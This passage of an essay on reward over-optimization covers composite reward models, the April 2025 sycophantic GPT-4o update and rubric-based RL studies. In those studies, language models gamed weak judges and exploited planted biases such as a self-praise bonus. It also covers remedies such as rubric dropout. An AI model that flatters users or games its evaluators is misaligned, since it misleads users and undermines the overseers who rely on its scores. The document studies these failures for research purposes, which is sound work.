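Unlike the members of an ensemble, which all score the same quality, the dimensions of a flourishing evaluator are supposed to score different ones. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) studied composites of different qualities in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*. Each component had a limit beyond which a higher score no longer indicated a better result, and the limits depended on how strongly the components were correlated. A developer therefore can't safely work out each component's limit separately.

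Moskovitz and colleagues proposed changing the weights during training to keep each component within its useful range. This resembles paying salespeople for reaching a fixed target instead of for every extra sale. The limits of that range are hard to find. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), which adapted the method, found its limit by comparing the reward with scores from a gold model, but a developer who had a gold measure of flourishing would need the composite much less.

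In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, because it made the model sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on a weighted set of reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

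Adding a component to a score can make a flattering answer beat an honest one, even if the main signal is left intact. Suppose the honest answer scores 80 on the main signal and 50 on user approval, while the flattering one scores 60 and 90. If the total is a weighted average, the flattering answer wins once approval carries more than a third of the weight.

OpenAI's checks missed the problem. The update did well on standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. The user trial was a poor audit measure because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that OpenAI had just added to the reward. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not publish an experiment that separated the effect of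 the new signal from the effects of the other changes. The case is therefore weaker evidence than the laboratory studies, but it involved a product that 500 million people used each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

### Training against rubrics

Rubrics are the closest thing in current AI training to a many-dimensional flourishing score. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on medical and scientific questions, each with its own list of criteria. They used a weak AI judge for some runs and a strong one for others. A panel of three leading models that were not used in training checked the results.

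With the weak judge, the model increasingly learned to get credit it did not deserve. At regular intervals, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met. In medicine, the share of these that all three panel members rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training with the weak judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with the strong judge.

The judges tended to give credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, implied something it should have stated, or discussed a related point instead of the required one. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors, but the proportions of each type were nearly the same for both. A better judge may therefore still have the same kinds of weakness.

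Better judging also could not fix a flawed rubric. When the panel used the rubric to compare the model trained by the strong judge with the original, it preferred the trained model on 85.8% of medical questions. When the same three models judged the answers without the rubric, they preferred the original on 78.4%. On a scale from 1 to 7, their average ratings without the rubric changed as follows:

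| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

The rubrics gave 90.2% of their weight to things an answer should contain, such as a particular fact or disclaimer, and only 8.6% to avoiding faults or getting facts right. Listing what a good answer should mention is much easier than foreseeing every way it could be misleading or long-winded. The trained model wrote longer answers with more claims, and more of those claims were false. Overall quality fell in all four main runs, but the exact figures are uncertain because Mahmoud and colleagues had no human ratings of overall quality and trained each version only once.

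The Flourishing AI Benchmark has a similar imbalance. Of its 25 questions about advice, only two can subtract points, one for harmful behaviour and one for refusing to answer without a reason. Being concise earns only 0.25 points. None of the questions asks directly whether the advice is factually correct. The large penalty for harm would discourage dangerous advice if the judge recognised it, but training a model on this rubric would also encourage long answers that touch on every dimension.

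### Planted flaws and random criteria

Real judges have many biases at once, so it is hard to tell which one a model has exploited. To avoid this problem, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, introduced one bias at a time by adding a bonus to the judge's score whenever an answer had some irrelevant feature, such as self-praise. In six of eight tests, the model learned to exploit the bonus.

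The model usually started exploiting the bias sooner when the favored feature already tended to appear in good answers. In tests on following instructions, it started exploiting a preference for certain words after 116 training steps and a preference for self-praise, which was more common in bad answers, after 478. Training with a biased score could leave a model worse than no training. One model scored 42.8% on a set of health questions before training, 47.4% after ordinary training, and 36.1% after training with the self-praise bonus.

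The most promising recent remedy is to vary the criteria. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) first trained models in the usual way and had a judge stronger than the training judge score them every 20 steps. On medical questions, the stronger judge's score for the largest model peaked at 31.2% and then declined, while the training judge's score rose to 72%. The researchers argued that a fixed bias in either judge could not explain this divergence, because it would shift that judge's scores but would not make them fall while the other judge's rose. By the end of training, answers consisted largely of headings and placeholder lists.

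They then left out a random 30% or 50% of the criteria at each step. On science questions, the largest model's score from the stronger judge fell 16.4 points from its peak when they left out half the criteria, compared with 21.5 points when they used them all. Leaving out similar criteria together worked better still. If three criteria test for the same thing, dropping each with a 50% chance removes all three only one time in eight, so a trick that satisfies them usually still earns a reward. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated good answers from bad ones did worse than using the rubric unchanged.

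Random criteria seem to work differently here than in the hospital manager example. That example relied on her dislike of risk, but ordinary reinforcement learning aims only for the highest average reward. Yang and colleagues suggest that dropping criteria makes the training signal noisier for answers that depend on a single trick, so the model learns such tricks more slowly. They present this as an intuition, not an established explanation.

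None of these methods has stopped the gaming altogether. Updating the evaluator with new human feedback also slows over-optimization, but the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that the benefits shrink with each round of updates. The rubric experiments used fairly small models, and none trained a model on a flourishing score.

### Which lessons carry over from institutions

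The most applicable lesson is that a weakness shared by the measures matters more than how many there are, as with the Soviet targets for output and labour productivity. If one language model acts as the expert judge for all seven dimensions of flourishing, a warm tone or a long answer might likewise raise all seven scores. Using different models for different dimensions would help, but Mahmoud and colleagues' results suggest that different models tend to make the same kinds of mistakes.

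Like people, the models trained on rubrics neglected what nobody measured. This neglect may do more damage in AI training. Unrewarded care fell only slightly under the British family doctors' scheme, probably because professional habits and concern for patients limited the harm. Developers can imitate habit to some extent by penalising a model for moving too far from its original behaviour. But Gao and colleagues found that this worked much like stopping the training early, since it gave no higher gold score for the same amount of change in the model.

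Officials also have limited time to look for ways to game an index, and most can think of only a few. Best-of-n sampling can compare thousands of answers to one question, so it is much more likely than they are to find a rare but very large scoring error.

Lessons about deterrence are less useful. A teacher who alters answer sheets usually knows it is wrong and worries about getting caught. Training can reinforce a trick without the model recognising it as one, and in that case a threat of punishment would not deter it. Catching a trick helps only if the developer then changes the reward or the model. But a model that only writes answers can't alter its evaluator's records, as police officers could, or lobby for a more favourable formula.

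The company that owns the model can lobby, though, as governments can. If customers or regulators started to care about flourishing scores, developers would have much the same incentives as the countries in the Doing Business ranking. They could press the benchmark's owners to change its components or weights. Leaving out faith, for example, would raise o3's score from 72 to 78. Because there is a reasonable case for that change, it would be hard to tell an honest request from a self-interested one.

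### What developers can do that governments can't

Before developers rely on an evaluator, they can plant a bias, train a model against the evaluator and see how soon things go wrong, without putting pupils or patients at risk. They can also pay for better checks where these matter most. Yang and colleagues used a stronger judge only for periodic checks because it cost about 20 times as much as their training judge. Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign that needed no outside judge. They measured how much a model's answers still depended on seeing the rubric, and this measure usually stopped improving at around the same time as the panel's scores.

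Mistakes are also easier to reverse. A developer who sees quality decline can restore an earlier version of the model, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in about a day. The patients in Bristol who lost their sight while their clinic met its targets had no such remedy. But restoring an earlier version does not undo what happened to users in the meantime, and someone has to notice the problem first.

An evaluator is also easier to keep hidden. A developer can leave it out of training, so the model has no chance to learn its weaknesses. But if the developer tests 50 versions of the model and releases the one that the hidden evaluator scores highest, the hidden evaluator becomes a target. This is best-of-n sampling applied to whole models instead of answers, and it makes the hidden evaluator a much weaker target than the evaluator used at every step of training.

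The biggest obstacle is that nobody has a quick, trustworthy measure of flourishing to check these evaluators against. In the maths experiment, researchers could check against correct answers, and in most of the others they relied on a stronger AI model. In Texas, researchers could eventually compare schools' ratings with what former pupils earned at 25. Hilliard and colleagues acknowledge that finding out whether a model's advice helps people flourish would similarly require following them over time. A developer could give different versions to randomly chosen users and pay an independent pollster to survey them a year later, but by then the developer would probably have replaced both.
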